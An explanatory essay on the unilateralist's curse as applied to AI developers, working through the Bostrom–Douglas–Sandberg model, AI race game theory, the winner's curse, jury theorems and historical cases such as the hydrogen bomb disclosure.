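# Unilateral high-variance action by AI developers and the unilateralist's curse

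## When one developer can act for everyone

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a group to act too often when any member can take a step that affects everyone and each member follows its own estimate of whether the step is worth taking. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) introduced the idea with cases from virology, geoengineering and nuclear secrecy. It is relevant to artificial intelligence because several developers (the companies and other bodies that build the most capable AI systems) can each do things that the rest of the world cannot prevent or undo.

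Suppose that five developers, A to E, have each trained a system of about the same power. Launching it might do great good, such as curing many diseases, or cause irreparable harm. All five care only about the common good and have studied the evidence carefully. A, B, C and D conclude that a launch would be harmful on balance. E concludes that it would be beneficial and launches, so the others' restraint does not prevent the launch. Bostrom and his co-authors give a larger example, in which twenty nations could each cool the planet by spraying sulfate aerosols. Nineteen decide not to, one goes ahead, and the earth's average temperature drops by almost one degree.

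An initiative is a step that a single actor can take alone and that affects everyone. A unilateralist situation is one in which each of several actors can carry out, or block, an initiative whatever the others want. Blocking counts because some initiatives need everyone's agreement. For example, a safety pact that takes effect only when all five developers sign gives each of them a veto. The true value of an initiative, written V*, is what it would actually contribute to the common good, compared with not taking it. In the model, V* does not depend on who acts, and it does not presuppose one theory of the good. A note in the earlier working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), allows the distribution of wellbeing to matter as well as its total.

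### The launch as a gamble

If the launch has a 90 percent chance of adding 10 units of value and a 10 percent chance of destroying 100, its expected value is the average of those outcomes weighted by their probabilities, or 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. Variance measures how far the outcomes lie from that average. It is the weighted average of their squared distances from −1, or 0.9 × 11² + 0.1 × 99² = 1,089. A small change to an existing product that is equally likely to gain 1 unit or lose 3 also has an expected value of −1, but its variance is only 4. The launch is a high-variance action, meaning that its possible outcomes lie far apart, from disaster to a very good future.

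Someone who cares only about expected value has no reason to prefer either gamble. But whether the launch has positive expected value depends on the probability of a rare event, which is hard to estimate. If p is the probability of disaster, the expected value is 10 − 110p, which is positive whenever p is below one in eleven, or about 9.1 percent. A and B put p at 11 percent, C and D at 10 percent, and E at 8 percent. So A and B value the launch at −2.1, C and D at −1, and E at +1.2. Suppose the true probability is 10 percent, so that V* is −1. The average of the five estimates is then exactly right, but the launch still happens because E's estimate is two or three percentage points below the others', for an event none of them has ever seen. Stuart Armstrong, an Oxford researcher, expected this pattern for small chances of extreme harm. He argued in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*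 (2016) that when people have little data, they fall back on their models, the models differ widely, and the curse "bites harder".

### Moves that one developer can make

Four moves come up often in discussions of AI. The first is releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, which lets anyone run and retrain it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the resulting risks as international and irreversible, with safeguards that users can remove fairly easily. The second is deploying a system that could help cause mass harm, for instance through cyberattacks or weapons development. The 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on average gave this risk a 21.5 percent likelihood of catastrophic harm. The third is letting AI systems take over AI research, so that they build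 and check their successors. Developers have gone part of the way, since according to the Singapore document they already automate major parts of safety and oversight. The fourth is a pivotal act, a single large act, usually done with advanced AI, meant to end the danger from all other AI projects.

These moves differ in how reversible they are. A developer can withdraw a capability it hosts on its own machines, but nobody can recall weights that others have copied. The curse is strongest when a move is irreversible, but Bostrom and colleagues find a milder form even in reversible cases, because the group spends resources on undoing mistakes, the damage may occur before anyone notices, and actors who disagree may keep reversing one another.

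Many unilateralist situations do little harm because existing institutions guard against it. Armstrong thought international negotiation made it very unlikely that one city would start cooling the planet over the world's objections. A chemist who identifies a promising but possibly harmful molecule can safely pass it on, because the many later stages of drug development are there to catch side effects. He expected the curse to matter most for extreme risks, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he named future AI as a case of all three.

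### Selfish gain, competitive pressure and honest error

So far, all five developers have had only good motives. Real developers also want revenue and fear their rivals, and either motive can lead to a harmful launch without any error of judgment.

Selfish gain can lead D to launch even though D still believes, correctly, that the launch is worth −1 to the world. This can happen if launching would earn D 3 units of profit and D would bear only a fifth of any harm. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models open-weight release and defines a developer's payoff as its profit minus χ times the harm, where χ is the share of the harm that the developer itself bears. The expected harm here is 10 units, so D expects 3 − 0.2 × 10 = +1 and launches. If a court would make D pay for half the harm, D expects 3 − 5 = −2 and holds back. Commey expects too much open release when openness wins a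 company users or undercuts a competitor's product while weak liability leaves third parties to bear the harm from misuse. A developer that earns its money from controlled access may instead restrict a model more than is good for society.

Competitive pressure works differently. Suppose that C has no interest in the profit and would gladly hold back, but dreads a world in which D has the leading system and C does not. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) illustrates this with two actors who each choose whether to race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every cognitive task. If neither races, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each actor does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 instead of 3. This is a prisoner's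 dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute this picture to advocates of racing and dispute it. They think that racing carries far greater risks, and that winning is worth less, than these payoffs imply.

An older model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), includes the risk of disaster explicitly. Each of n teams picks a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first, and its AI succeeds with probability s and ends in disaster with probability 1 − s. If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, each chooses s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. µ is the range over which capability varies, so a high µ makes capability matter more than cutting corners on safety. e is the enmity between teams, which runs from 0 (indifference to who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster). With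 µ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5. Five teams choose 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster, even though every team knows exactly how much risk its own choice creates. Halving the enmity among the five lowers the chance of disaster to 60 percent.

A race can also be a coordination game rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, model two countries that choose between a baseline pace and a faster, riskier one. The winner gets A, the other country gets B, and both lose c if either speeds up. If its rival speeds up, a country loses c whatever it does, so it does better to speed up too. If its rival keeps to the baseline, it does better to speed up only if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, where x is the slower country's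 chance of winning. With A at 10, B at 2 and x at 0.25, the race is a prisoner's dilemma when c is below 2 and a coordination game when c is above 2. In the coordination game, mutual restraint is stable as long as each country believes that the other will keep to it.

Other models differ on whether the risk of catastrophe deters players from racing. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), that risk enters every player's payoff identically and cancels out, so even an enormous risk deters nobody. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a severe enough catastrophe can give purely self-interested states a reason to stop. The result depends largely on whether holding back lowers the risk a player faces. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe players earn 2 each per round and two safe players only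 1, so a single round is not a dilemma. Over the whole race, two safe players expect 59, while two unsafe players expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Mutual caution therefore has the higher expected payoff once the risk of disaster passes about 13 percent.

E launches only because it has misjudged the risk, since it wants exactly what A wants and gains nothing by being first. The curse concerns this kind of honest error among actors who all want the common good. E need not be an optimist by temperament, because the curse appears even when overestimates and underestimates are equally common. The 2013 working paper treats optimism bias as a separate problem, because a biased developer would be likely to go wrong even if it were the only developer. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects to the common description of the curse as a collective action problem,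 since the result depends on agents who take their own estimates at face value. The curse cannot arise in the RAND model, because both countries have the same information and see the risks and benefits alike.

A developer may race because it sincerely believes the world will be better off if it wins than if a more careless or authoritarian rival does. This motive falls between a race and the unilateralist's curse. As in the curse, the developer is making a judgment about the common good, and it can get this wrong even if it is honest. But the value of the initiative depends on who carries it out, which the basic model rules out, and each of the five developers may hold this belief about itself.

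Convincing all five developers that the risk is 10 percent would distinguish the causes. E would stop, but D, who already knew the risk, would still want the profit, and C would still fear D.

In a real industry, all of this can happen in the same month. E announces a launch date in good faith. C, which would have waited, cuts its safety testing short to avoid launching late. D uses E's sincere argument as a respectable reason for a launch it wanted for profit anyway. Outsiders then hear three developers appeal to the common good and can't easily tell which of them means it. Bostrom and colleagues note the same difficulty with vetoes in the United Nations Security Council, where some presumably serve national interests and others may reflect honest disagreement, but governments often defend them as serving the common good.

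Remedies that work for one developer don't work well for another. Liability restrains D but not E, which already counts all the harm and would launch even if it had to pay for all of it. C needs an agreement that lets it check whether the others comply, which is also what Abraham and colleagues recommend to rival countries. E has little reason to sign one, since it believes the agreement would withhold a benefit from everybody. E needs the evidence and reasoning of the other four, or a rule that stops it from acting on its own estimate alone. But developers that meet to compare their estimates of harm would do well not to compare their progress too, because in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the outcome is always safest when no team knows anyone's capabilities.

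### A coalition can still be one actor

Merging works well against a race but much less well against the unilateralist's curse. In most versions of the race model, having fewer teams increases safety, and partners have no reason to cut corners to beat each other. But suppose that D, now with good motives again, merges with E and they average their estimates. They put the risk at 9 percent, which makes the launch worth +0.1, so they go ahead. Even if they discussed the decision carefully, a coalition that decides by itself is still a single actor with a single estimate to everyone outside it, and A, B and C have no more say than before.

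Bringing in all five would correct the error in this example, since their average is right, but it wouldn't do so in general. Pooling cancels out mistakes only to the extent that they are independent, and five companies with similar staff, evidence and hopes for the technology may well share the same ones. A vote among only those able to act would also be skewed. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some actors lack the ability to carry out an initiative precisely because they judged it a bad idea and stopped working towards it. In AI, the vote would leave out any company or university that declined to build such systems because it thought them too dangerous, along with the billions of people who would be affected.

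Helping powerful people agree can also be risky. The 2013 working paper describes mafia bosses who have formed a cartel that any one of them could break up by leaving. Society is better off if each boss leaves as soon as that seems best to him than if the bosses learn to defer to one another. The bosses might even believe that they serve the common good. Similarly, a group of developers that settles its disagreements becomes better able to act, but whether that helps anyone else depends on what the group decides to do.

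The same problem applies to national governments. If every developer defers to the law of its own country, governments make the decision instead, and the country that thinks best of the initiative is most likely to allow it.

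## The unilateralist's curse: how honest errors add up to too much action

Although E's error in the example of the five developers could have been bad luck, a group of five honest developers would make such a mistake more often than not under the standard assumptions of the model that Bostrom and colleagues published in 2016.

### The model

N actors can each carry out the same initiative, and none of them knows its true value, V*. Each forms an estimate equal to V* plus a random error d, and acts if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent and come from the same distribution. F(d) is the probability that an error is no larger than d.

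Suppose that V* is negative. An actor rightly holds back as long as its error is no larger than −V*, since it would have to overrate the initiative by more than that to see it as positive. The probability of holding back is therefore F(−V*). Nothing happens only if all N actors hold back, and because their errors are independent, the probability of that is F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times. The probability that at least one of them acts is

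P = 1 − F(−V*)^N.

If V* = −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then F(1) is 0.841, and a single actor wrongly goes ahead about 16 percent of the time. With more actors, each just as careful, the chance that at least one wrongly goes ahead rises. It is 1 − 0.841², or 29 percent, with two actors, 49.9 percent with four (the paper has it passing 50 percent at this point), 58 percent with five, 82 percent with ten and 97 percent with twenty.

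The risk of wrongful action depends on the size of V* relative to the errors. In the launch example, each percentage point in the probability of disaster changes the expected value by 1.1 units, so a standard deviation of 1 unit means that developers typically misjudge that probability by less than one percentage point. This is a generous assumption about their accuracy, since the event has never happened. If the standard deviation were three percentage points, a single developer would wrongly launch 38 percent of the time, and at least one of five would do so 91 percent of the time.

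The expected loss is the harm multiplied by the chance that someone causes it. With five actors whose errors have a standard deviation of 1, an initiative worth −0.5 goes ahead 84 percent of the time, for an expected loss of 0.42. One worth −1 has an expected loss of 0.58. One worth −2 goes ahead only 11 percent of the time, for an expected loss of 0.22, and one worth −3 goes ahead less than 1 percent of the time. Moderately bad initiatives therefore have the highest expected loss, because they do real harm but still look good to somebody. This result assumes that errors follow a bell curve, in which large errors are very rare. If large errors are more common, worse initiatives go ahead more often.

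Bostrom and colleagues prove in their 2013 working paper that P rises towards 1 as actors are added, unless F(−V*) equals 1. If F(−V*) is less than 1, multiplying it by itself once for each added actor brings the product towards zero. If it equals 1, nobody ever makes a large enough mistake, so the initiative never happens however many actors there are. For example, if no developer could overrate a launch by more than 0.8 units, none of them would go ahead with a launch worth −1.

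### Why the errors don't cancel out

Each actor in this model is as likely to underrate an initiative as to overrate it, so the errors would tend to cancel out if the group acted on its average estimate. But somebody acts whenever the highest estimate is above zero, and the highest of several estimates tends to be too high. With five actors and normal errors, it is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the true value. If V* is −1, the highest estimate averages +0.16, although a typical estimate is −1. A and B's pessimism can't offset E's optimism, because however low their estimates are, the most they can do is not launch.

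Auction theorists call a similar effect the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) traces the idea to three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, who described it in 1971. Several companies bid for the right to drill on the same tract, which is worth about the same to all of them. Their experts' estimates may be right on average, but the company with the highest estimate is likely to win and then find less oil than it expected. A book extract in Fortune (2025) explains the engineers' insight that the auctions a company won were not a random sample of its bids, because it won where its geologists had been especially hopeful.

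Thaler describes an experiment by Max Bazerman and William Samuelson that shows how strong the effect can be. They ran 48 auctions among business students for jars of coins and other objects, each worth $8. The students' estimates were too low on average, with a mean of $5.13, but the mean winning bid was $10.01, so the average winner lost about $2. Pessimism doesn't remove the unilateralist's curse either. If five developers each underrated launches by half a unit on average, at least one would still carry out a launch worth −1 about 29 percent of the time.

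Other experiments suggest that overbidding comes more from the situation than from a general eagerness to bid. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) compares theory with bids that Charles Holt and Roger Sherman collected in 1994. In a design that produces the winner's curse, the mean bid was 3.78, while fully rational bidders would offer about 3. In a design without the curse, the mean bid was 2.03 and the rational bid was about 2. In a third design, which leads people to bid too little, the mean bid was 0.74 and the rational bid was about 1.

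The evidence from real oil auctions is more mixed. Thaler cites one analysis of 1,223 Gulf of Mexico leases, issued between 1954 and 1969, which found an average loss of about $192,000 per lease. Another analysis of the same sales used different assumptions about prices and interest and found that the companies made money, but that 12 of the 18 main bidders would have earned more if they had lowered all their bids.

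In the winner's curse, an oil company that overbids loses its own money, which gives it a reason to learn, and it gets another chance at the next auction. In the unilateralist's curse, by contrast, a developer that wrongly launches a dangerous system imposes most of the loss on other people, and there may be no next time. Both curses depend on actors who take their own estimates at face value.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

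Adding judges can also make a group more likely to be right, as the French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785 for majority voting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the theorem assumes that people vote independently on a question with two possible answers, and that each has the same probability, above one half, of being right. The probability that the majority is right then increases with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

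Each of these developers has an 84 percent chance of correctly judging a launch worth −1. A majority of three is right 93 percent of the time, and a majority of five 97 percent. But if any one of the five can launch alone, the group avoids the mistake only when all five are right, which happens 42 percent of the time. The same five independent judgments therefore lead to a wrongful launch 3 percent of the time under majority rule and 58 percent of the time when any developer can launch alone. Averaging the five estimates would reduce this to about 1 percent, because it uses the size of each estimate as well as its sign.

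### Shared errors and unequal accuracy

The model's least realistic assumption is probably that errors are independent. Judges who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they share evidence, concepts, methods and circumstances. If five developers rely on the same safety test and it misses a danger, all five will be too optimistic.

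Shared errors weaken the curse. If the developers' errors are entirely shared, the chance of a wrong launch is 16 percent no matter how many developers there are. If half of the variance is shared, the chance is 41 percent for five developers and 65 percent for twenty, compared with 58 and 97 percent when their errors are independent. The chance still rises with each added developer, because each brings some error of its own.

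However, shared errors also weaken the main alternative, a majority vote. When half of the variance is shared, a majority of five wrongly approves the launch 11 percent of the time instead of 3 percent. If the error is wholly shared, a vote is no safer than a single developer's decision, and there are no dissenters to warn the others.

Differences in accuracy also matter, because the least accurate actors have the most influence. If four careful developers have errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, at least one of them will carry out a launch worth −1 only 9 percent of the time. Adding a careless developer whose errors have a standard deviation of 2 raises the figure to 37 percent. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains in *The quest for the perfect auction* (2020) that badly informed bidders in an auction should bid lower or stay out altogether. Under the simple rule in the model,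 badly informed developers do the reverse and act on bad initiatives more often than anyone else.

*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* applies the idea to groups that campaign for AI systems that might deserve moral consideration. It adds that an actor prone to misjudging an initiative is also likely to carry it out badly, which would lower V* when such an actor goes first. People who tolerate more risk would also act more often. But better judgment helps a great deal. If ten organisations each have a 10 percent chance of error, they all avoid a given mistake only 35 percent of the time. If outside criticism and internal checks cut that chance to 3 percent, they all avoid it 74 percent of the time.

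### Reversible and beneficial initiatives

If a launch can be undone, somebody is just as likely to launch, but the expected loss is smaller. If withdrawing a bad system in time prevents four fifths of the harm, the expected loss from five developers falls from 0.58 to 0.12, slightly less than the 0.16 expected from a single developer whose launch can't be undone. Reversibility may even make it worth letting people try things. *Digital minds advocacy* accepts that freedom to act alone can be beneficial when the harm is minor and easy to undo, or when the actor bears the downsides and everyone shares the benefits.

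The result also changes if V* is positive. For a launch worth +1, a single developer would wrongly hold back 16 percent of the time, but the benefit is lost only if all five hold back, which happens about once in 10,000 cases. A group whose members can act alone therefore rarely misses good initiatives. Armstrong makes a related point that a market society depends on innovators who pursue ideas most people consider worthless. The curse is a good reason for caution for an individual entrepreneur, who will probably fail, but it is not an argument against entrepreneurship.

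Whether letting people act alone does more harm than good therefore depends on what they want to do. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, worked this out for companies and economies three decades before the paper on the curse. In their example, two people judge good and bad projects, and each is right 84 percent of the time. If either person can approve a project alone, 97 percent of good projects and 29 percent of bad ones go ahead. If both must approve, those figures fall to 71 percent and about 3 percent.

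The rules differ only when the two people disagree, so the question is whether the projects they disagree about are worth doing on average. Let α be the share of projects that are good, x₁ the gain from a good one and x₂ the loss from a bad one. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that one person approves a good project and a bad one. Sah and Stiglitz show that letting either person approve is better if

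α x₁ p₁(1 − p₁) > (1 − α) x₂ p₂(1 − p₂).

When both people are right 84 percent of the time about good and bad projects alike, the terms in p cancel out. If gains and losses are also equal, acting alone is better whenever more than half of the projects are good. But if a bad project loses ten times what a good one gains, acting alone is better only when more than ten in eleven are good. This is why the curse is much more worrying for a technology that might cause a catastrophe than for a new kind of shop.

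### Spoiling

Bostrom and colleagues treat spoiling, in which one actor blocks an initiative that needs everyone's participation, as the unilateralist's curse in reverse. They illustrate it with the Norse god Baldr, whom the goddess of the underworld would release only if everything in the world wept for him. Everything did except one giantess, so Baldr remained in the underworld.

Suppose that the safety pact that needs all five developers' signatures is worth +1. Each developer wrongly judges it harmful with probability 16 percent, so the chance that at least one refuses to sign is 58 percent, exactly the chance that one of them would carry out a launch worth −1. The most pessimistic developer now decides. Between these extremes are rules that require some but not all of the five to agree:

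| Developers who must agree | Chance that an initiative worth −1 goes ahead | Chance that an initiative worth +1 fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 18% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3% | 3% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 18% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 58% |

Requiring one other developer to agree removes most of the danger from a harmful launch and sacrifices almost none of the benefits. But both developers can still be wrong, and this will happen more often than the table shows if they share the same evidence.

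The United Nations Security Council also has five members that can block a resolution alone: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. If they judged every resolution honestly and independently, with errors of the size assumed here, at least one of them would veto a resolution worth +1 more often than not. Real vetoes may serve national interests as well. In the Council's early years the Soviet Union often blocked applications for UN membership, and more recently Russia and China have blocked resolutions on Syria. In 2011 the United States vetoed a resolution condemning Israeli settlements, arguing that it would hinder peace talks.

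### Rabbits and the hydrogen bomb

In the mid-nineteenth century Australia had almost no wild rabbits, although many people could have introduced them. In 1859 a wealthy landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two from England, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm" and would provide some hunting and a touch of home. They multiplied enormously and destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom and colleagues offer this as a case where acting alone clearly turned out badly, and it shows how one person's low estimate of a risk can affect a whole continent. But it fits the model imperfectly, because Austin wanted rabbits to hunt rather than to serve the common good, and the others who could have imported them may never have thought about it.

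The hydrogen bomb case is a better match in its motives. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how the bomb worked, and each had decided to keep the mechanism secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed that secrecy let a small security elite make nuclear policy without proper public scrutiny, so they worked out the mechanism and published it. They accepted that this might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa to build the bomb, but thought that weakening nuclear secrecy was worth it. The four governments' restraint made no difference once a fifth party knew the secret and disagreed about keeping it. N is fixed in the model, but here it grew as knowledge spread, and a secret lasts only if every new person who learns it also decides to keep it.

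Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether publication was a mistake. In any case, neither story could establish how often the curse occurs, since the curse is a claim about many decisions rather than any single one.

They also describe the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. He assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which according to Bostrom and colleagues set off the British atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use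 the weapon offensively.

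## What a developer should infer from being the only one willing to act

E's choice to launch matters only if the other four developers, A, B, C and D, all hold back, because if any of them launches, the world gets the system anyway. So E can ask what it should believe in that decisive case alone. If the others hold back, they presumably think the launch is a bad idea, and E has no special reason to trust its own judgment over theirs. E can reason this way without contacting anyone, because it only has to imagine that the others hold back.

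In a simple version of the argument, a launch is equally likely beforehand to be good or bad, and each developer has a private signal (its own evidence) that is right 75 percent of the time, independently of the others. E's signal is favourable, which by itself gives the launch a 75 percent chance of being good. If the other four developers simply follow their own signals, E's choice is decisive only when all four of their signals are unfavourable. Each signal shifts the odds by a factor of three. E's signal cancels one of the four, and the other three make the odds 27 to 1 against the launch being good, which is a chance of less than 4 percent.

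Auction theorists call the equivalent adjustment bid shading. Bostrom and colleagues explain that a rational bidder works out what the object would be worth if its own bid won, and therefore bids less than its first estimate. An actor in a unilateralist situation should likewise value the initiative on the assumption that its own estimate is the highest. If the actor is deciding whether to spoil the initiative, it should assume that its estimate is the lowest, so a developer about to refuse the safety pact should ask why the other four are willing to sign.

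Bostrom and colleagues also consider Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people with the same prior beliefs cannot disagree once their opinions are common knowledge among them. This would also remove the unilateralist's curse, but only if everyone's honest opinion could become known to everyone else, whereas the argument from the decisive case requires no communication.

### Why no simple rule is stable

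If E should distrust its favourable signal, so should every other optimist. The post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* works out what follows by looking for an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which no actor could do better by changing only its own conduct. It uses methods from Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's 1998 analysis of jury voting.

"Follow your own signal" is not an equilibrium in the simple version. If all n actors did this, an optimist in the decisive case would know that the other n − 1 had unfavourable signals. The probability that the initiative is good would then be

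1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^(n−2)),

where p is the accuracy of each signal. With three or more actors this is always below one half, so the optimist would do better to hold back.

The rule "never act" fails for the opposite reason. If the others would hold back regardless of their evidence, an optimist learns nothing about the initiative from their restraint. Its own signal still implies a 75 percent chance that the initiative is good, so it should act. But every other optimist can reason the same way, and once they all act on their signals, restraint becomes informative again.

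The argument stops going round in circles if optimists act only some of the time. Suppose that pessimists always hold back and each optimist acts with probability x. Another actor's silence is then weaker evidence, because it could come from a pessimist or from an optimist that happened to hold back. In equilibrium, x takes the value at which the silence of all the others exactly offsets an optimist's own signal:

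p/(1 − p) = [(1 − (1 − p)x) / (1 − px)]^(n−1).

The left side is the odds in favour of the initiative from the optimist's signal. The right side is the odds against it from the silence of the other n − 1 actors, where 1 − (1 − p)x is the chance that one actor stays silent if the initiative is bad and 1 − px is the chance if it is good. If optimists acted more often than the equation implies, silence would be stronger evidence against the initiative and each optimist would prefer to hold back. If they acted less often, each would prefer to act.

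### Fifteen careful actors

The post applies this to fifteen actors whose signals are 75 percent accurate. It assumes that the odds are even beforehand and that acting wrongly is as bad as wrongly holding back. Each optimist then acts about 15 percent of the time. One actor's silence shifts the odds against the initiative by only about 8 percent, but fourteen silences shift them by a factor of about three. The results under this rule and three others are as follows.

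| Rule for fifteen actors | A bad initiative goes ahead | A good initiative does not | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own signal | 99% | almost never | 49% |
| Optimists act 15% of the time | 43% | 18% | 30% |
| One appointed actor decides | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Fifteen actors who follow their own signals do barely better than a coin toss. Careful reasoning cuts the chance of a harmful step from 99 to 43 percent, but the group would still make fewer mistakes if it picked one member at random and ignored the rest. Adding more careful actors raises the overall error, from 25 percent with two to 27 percent with three, and it approaches 31 percent as the number grows.

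Leaving the decision to one appointed developer is also an equilibrium. If the other fourteen never act, the appointed developer should follow its signal. None of the fourteen gains by acting on a favourable signal, because doing so changes the outcome only when the appointed developer's signal is unfavourable, and the two opposing signals leave even odds that acting is good. But fifteen developers that cannot communicate have no way to settle which of them should decide. A majority vote needs even more coordination, though it does far better because it counts all fifteen signals. Developers reasoning separately cannot match that result, however well each of them reasons.

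The results also depend on how bad each error is relative to the other. If acting wrongly is twice as bad as wrongly holding back, each optimist acts only about 6 percent of the time. A bad initiative then goes ahead 19 percent of the time, but the group misses a good one 52 percent of the time. If acting wrongly is more than three times as bad, nobody acts, since a 75 percent chance of being right wouldn't justify the risk even for a lone actor. According to the post, the opposite can also happen. Suppose three actors have signals that are 60 percent accurate, and missing a good initiative is nine times as bad as carrying out a bad one. A 10 percent chance that the initiative is good is then enough to justify acting, and the chance is 23 percent even if all three signals are unfavourable. Each actor should therefore act whatever its signal, even if it thinks the initiative is probably harmful.

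### How much more cautious to be

Developers can usually estimate how good or bad an action would be, so they can use a threshold instead of chance and act only if their estimate is high enough. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold for actors who cannot communicate. They assume that the true value V* follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that each actor's estimate equals V* plus an independent normal error with the same standard deviation. All the actors know this and know that the others are using the same threshold.

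A single actor should act on any estimate above zero. With two actors the threshold rises to 0.54, and with four it reaches 1, even though an estimate of 1 is strong evidence under these assumptions. Taken alone, an estimate of 1 gives the initiative an expected value of +0.5 (half the estimate, because the estimate and the prior are equally reliable).

The same calculation gives a threshold of about 1.13 for five developers. A launch worth −1 would then happen about 8 percent of the time instead of 58 percent, while the chance of missing a launch worth +1 would rise from 0.01 percent to about 5 percent. The method does not guarantee a good outcome in a particular case. E would still launch, because its estimate of +1.2 is just above the threshold.

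Averaged over all the values that V* might take, however, caution helps. Five developers who act on any positive estimate gain 0.21 units per decision, one appointed developer gains 0.28, five who use the threshold gain 0.33, and five who pool their estimates gain 0.36. Perfect knowledge would yield 0.40. Five developers who apply the threshold separately do better than a single decider in this model because they act only on the strongest evidence. This was not true in the example with fifteen actors, where signals came in only two kinds and a threshold could not distinguish one optimist's evidence from another's.

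Bostrom and colleagues conclude that this method would typically be infeasible in practice. People only approximate ideal reasoners, the value of an initiative rarely comes as a number that several actors can compare, and each actor has to know or guess how many others there are. The post gives a more hopeful view, citing evidence from a jury experiment and real auctions that people and companies do take some account of the decisive case.

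### What the others' restraint is worth

How much E should infer also depends on why the others hold back. In the simple version with five developers, the chance that the launch is good is less than 4 percent if the other four independently judge it bad. If two of the four never studied the question, their inaction is not evidence, and the chance is 25 percent. If all four relied on the same safety test, their opinions count as one unfavourable signal, which E's favourable one offsets, and the chance is 50 percent. If A holds back only because a launch would hurt its existing business, E should discount A's restraint however well informed A is.

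In the hydrogen bomb case, the four governments' secrecy could be read as four judgments against publication, but it was poor evidence about the common good if the staff of *The Progressive* were right that it served a small security elite. An eager developer can nearly always think of a similar explanation for others' restraint. To discount that restraint honestly, E needs evidence about the others' motives and what they have examined, and it should allow that they may know something it doesn't.

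### Juries

A jury that must be unanimous to convict, and otherwise acquits, has the same structure as a unilateralist situation. One juror can acquit alone, just as one developer can launch alone. A juror who leans towards innocence is decisive only when all the others vote to convict, and their votes are strong evidence of guilt. Feddersen and Pesendorfer concluded that such a juror will sometimes vote to convict even when their own reading of the evidence points to innocence. In their model, requiring unanimity can therefore lead to more convictions of innocent people than majority rule.

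Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) tested the theory in the laboratory in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*. According to *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, individual jurors did respond to the strategic considerations the theory describes. But contrary to the theory, juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule. Guarnaschelli and colleagues could account for both findings with a model called quantal response equilibrium, in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes, and expect others to make them too.

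Occasional mistakes matter much more when one person can decide the outcome. If each of six jurors mistakenly votes to acquit 5 percent of the time, at least one does so in 26 percent of trials. On a jury, these mistakes protect innocent defendants, though they would also free guilty ones. Among developers that can act alone, similar mistakes would lead to launches. The experiment is therefore more encouraging about individual reasoning than about groups, and the 43 percent in the example with fifteen actors may be too low for real people.

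### Auctions in the laboratory and at sea

The students who overpaid for jars of coins in Bazerman and Samuelson's experiment made a common mistake. Charness and Levin (2007), in *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, call the winner's curse one of the most robust and persistent departures from theory in experimental economics. Bidders can go wrong by not thinking through what winning would imply, or by misjudging how their rivals bid. Koch and Penczynski conclude that a good model of these auctions has to allow for both problems. A developer that reasons from the decisive case must likewise draw the correct inference from the others' restraint and know how readily they would have acted.

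Koch and Penczynski also describe an experiment by Gary Charness, Dan Levin and David Schmeidler (2014) in which the winner's curse appeared even though all the bidders had the same public information. Part of it came from people estimating the value differently from that information, and part from poor bidding. If this carries over to AI, publishing every safety test would not be enough to stop E, which could read the same results more hopefully than the others.

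Oil companies seem to have done better than students. *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions* (Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter, 2003) studied American offshore leases sold between 1954 and 1970 in areas where nobody had yet drilled. Typically, six companies paid about $2 million each for a shared seismic survey of a large area, then interpreted the data very differently. Each company usually rejected at least half of the area before studying the rest more closely. The paper also compared the bids with what the tracts turned out to be worth.

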